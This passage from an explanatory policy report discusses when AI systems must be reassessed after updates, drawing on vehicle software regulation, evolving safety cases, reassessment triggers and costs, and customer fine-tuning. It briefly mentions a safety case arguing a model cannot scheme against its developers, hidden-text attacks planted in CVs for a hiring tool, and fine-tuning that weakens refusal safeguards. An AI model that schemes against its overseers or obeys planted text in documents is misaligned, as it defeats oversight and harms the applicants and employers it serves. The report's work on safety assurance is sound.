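The regulation combines an audit of the company, a fixed expiry date and a judgement about each update. This probably works more easily for cars than it would for AI, because many approval rules for cars set physical limits that an authority can test, such as a maximum stopping distance, and nobody has set a comparable limit for bias in a shortlist.

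The available evidence on results concerns procedure and does not show whether fewer faulty updates reach drivers. In September 2025, several national delegations opposed automatically recognising other countries' certificates for management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Authorities may hesitate to rely on each other's audits because auditing a company's procedures leaves so much to the auditor's judgment. In May 2026, more than five years after the regulation entered into force, a UN working group was still reviewing proposals on the continued validity of approvals, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Experts have also had to clarify when a manufacturer must assign an identifier, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*.

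### Safety cases that change with the system

Whoever judges a change needs to know which parts of the old assessment depended on what changed. A safety case can help. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

In aviation, rail and nuclear energy, operators maintain the safety case for as long as the system is in use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends the same for AI. The paper examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot scheme, meaning work secretly against its developers. It recommends that developers record which events require a reassessment, and the limits on model version, setting and capability beyond which the argument no longer holds. Otherwise, it warns, even a good safety case "degrades silently" as the system changes.

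*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes linking each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence. Monitoring software can then record whether the assumptions still hold. Part of a safety case for the hiring tool might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Holds only while |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning a disability rarely changes the shortlist | 1,000 pairs of artificial CVs | the language model, prompts and disability filter stay the same |
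| Hidden text in a CV does little harm | simulated attacks | the model and prompts stay the same, and the tool cannot operate other software |
| An investigator can trace every score | the log specification and sample records | the log format stays the same |

If the company changes its log format, it has to renew only the evidence for the third claim. Adding calendar access undermines the evidence on hidden text because it breaks a written assumption, even though the old attack tests would still give the same results. The fine-tune affects both claims that depend on the language model.

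*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds claims that compare versions, such as the claim that a new version is no less safe than the one before. It also recommends performance indicators tied to particular claims, time stamps on all evidence, and a way to return to an earlier version.

Some systems already work this way. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes SMIRK, an automotive system that pairs a safety case with a monitor for inputs unlike those it was built for. It also describes ACR Assess-AI, which compares the output of medical imaging systems in several facilities with diagnoses drawn from radiologists' reports. Experts then follow up on the results. Outputs are easier to check in imaging than in hiring, because a radiologist has usually written a report on the same scan.

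The method saves the most work when a company changes the software around the model. When the model itself changes, most claims need to be reassessed, because nobody can say in advance which ones the change affects. A company that maintains its own safety case could also weaken the assumptions a little with each release, so an auditor would need the earlier versions of the safety case as well as the latest one.

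### Combining the rules

Most of these rules work better together than alone because they fail in different ways. But the other triggers add very little if a company fully assesses every version, and most of them have nothing to trigger if the law never requires versions to be examined. Authorities can still audit a company's procedures alongside any of the other rules, as they do with carmakers.

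For the company that makes the hiring tool, a reasonable combination would involve five tasks:

1. Before the first sale, it writes a narrow plan for routine retraining, and somebody outside the company reads it.
2. It automatically compares every release with the previous one and with version 1.0.
3. It reassesses the affected claims when it replaces or fine-tunes the language model, adds a tool or data source, extends the tool to other jobs, weakens a safeguard or gets a test result outside its limits.
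4. Once a year, it repeats the full assessment with fresh test data, even if nothing seems to have changed.
5. Every three years, an auditor checks whether it has followed its own procedures.

Checking 120 differing results a week at a minute each would take two hours, or about 104 hours a year, which is manageable. Two or three full assessments a year would cost roughly €48,000 to €121,000 by the Commission's estimate, compared with more than €1 million for assessing every release. That is still a lot for a small company. The yearly repeat and the two outside checks also go beyond what the Act requires for such a tool.

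Compute or spending would determine only whether the rules apply to a frontier developer. The developer would run light tests on every release, giving the model the best tools and longest running time available to customers. It would do a full assessment when a test score came within the developer's safety margin, when it added powerful tools or much more running time, when a safeguard failed, and in any case every six months. It would also tell the regulator about major decisions about models it uses only internally, and an auditor would check its procedures.

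Such a developer would need several teams, or would have to reuse the results that a change had not affected. If one team tests a model for the four named risks at the Code's benchmark pace, two rounds a year take 160 business days. A single unplanned reassessment would bring the total to 240, nearly the whole working year.

When a customer fine-tunes a model, the two companies need to cooperate. Williams and colleagues suggest that the original developer include a buffer in its assessment for the changes customers are likely to make, and tell customers the limits. For example, the AI company could test how well its safeguards hold up after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 ordinary examples. The software company, with its 5,000 recruiters' notes, would then only have to show that it had stayed within that limit and test the tool for risks specific to hiring.

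Outside such limits, Williams and colleagues would require customers to register if they significantly and knowingly alter a regulated model's safeguards, or have other reasons to believe the risk could have become unacceptable. These customers would also have to show that the risk had stayed acceptable or that they had reduced it. This would spare most small firms, but a company that weakens a model's safeguards by accident and never tests it may have no reason to believe anything is wrong. A short refusal test after every fine-tune would catch many of these cases at little cost. The AI company could run the test automatically for models on its own servers, but whoever fine-tunes a downloaded model would have to run it themselves.
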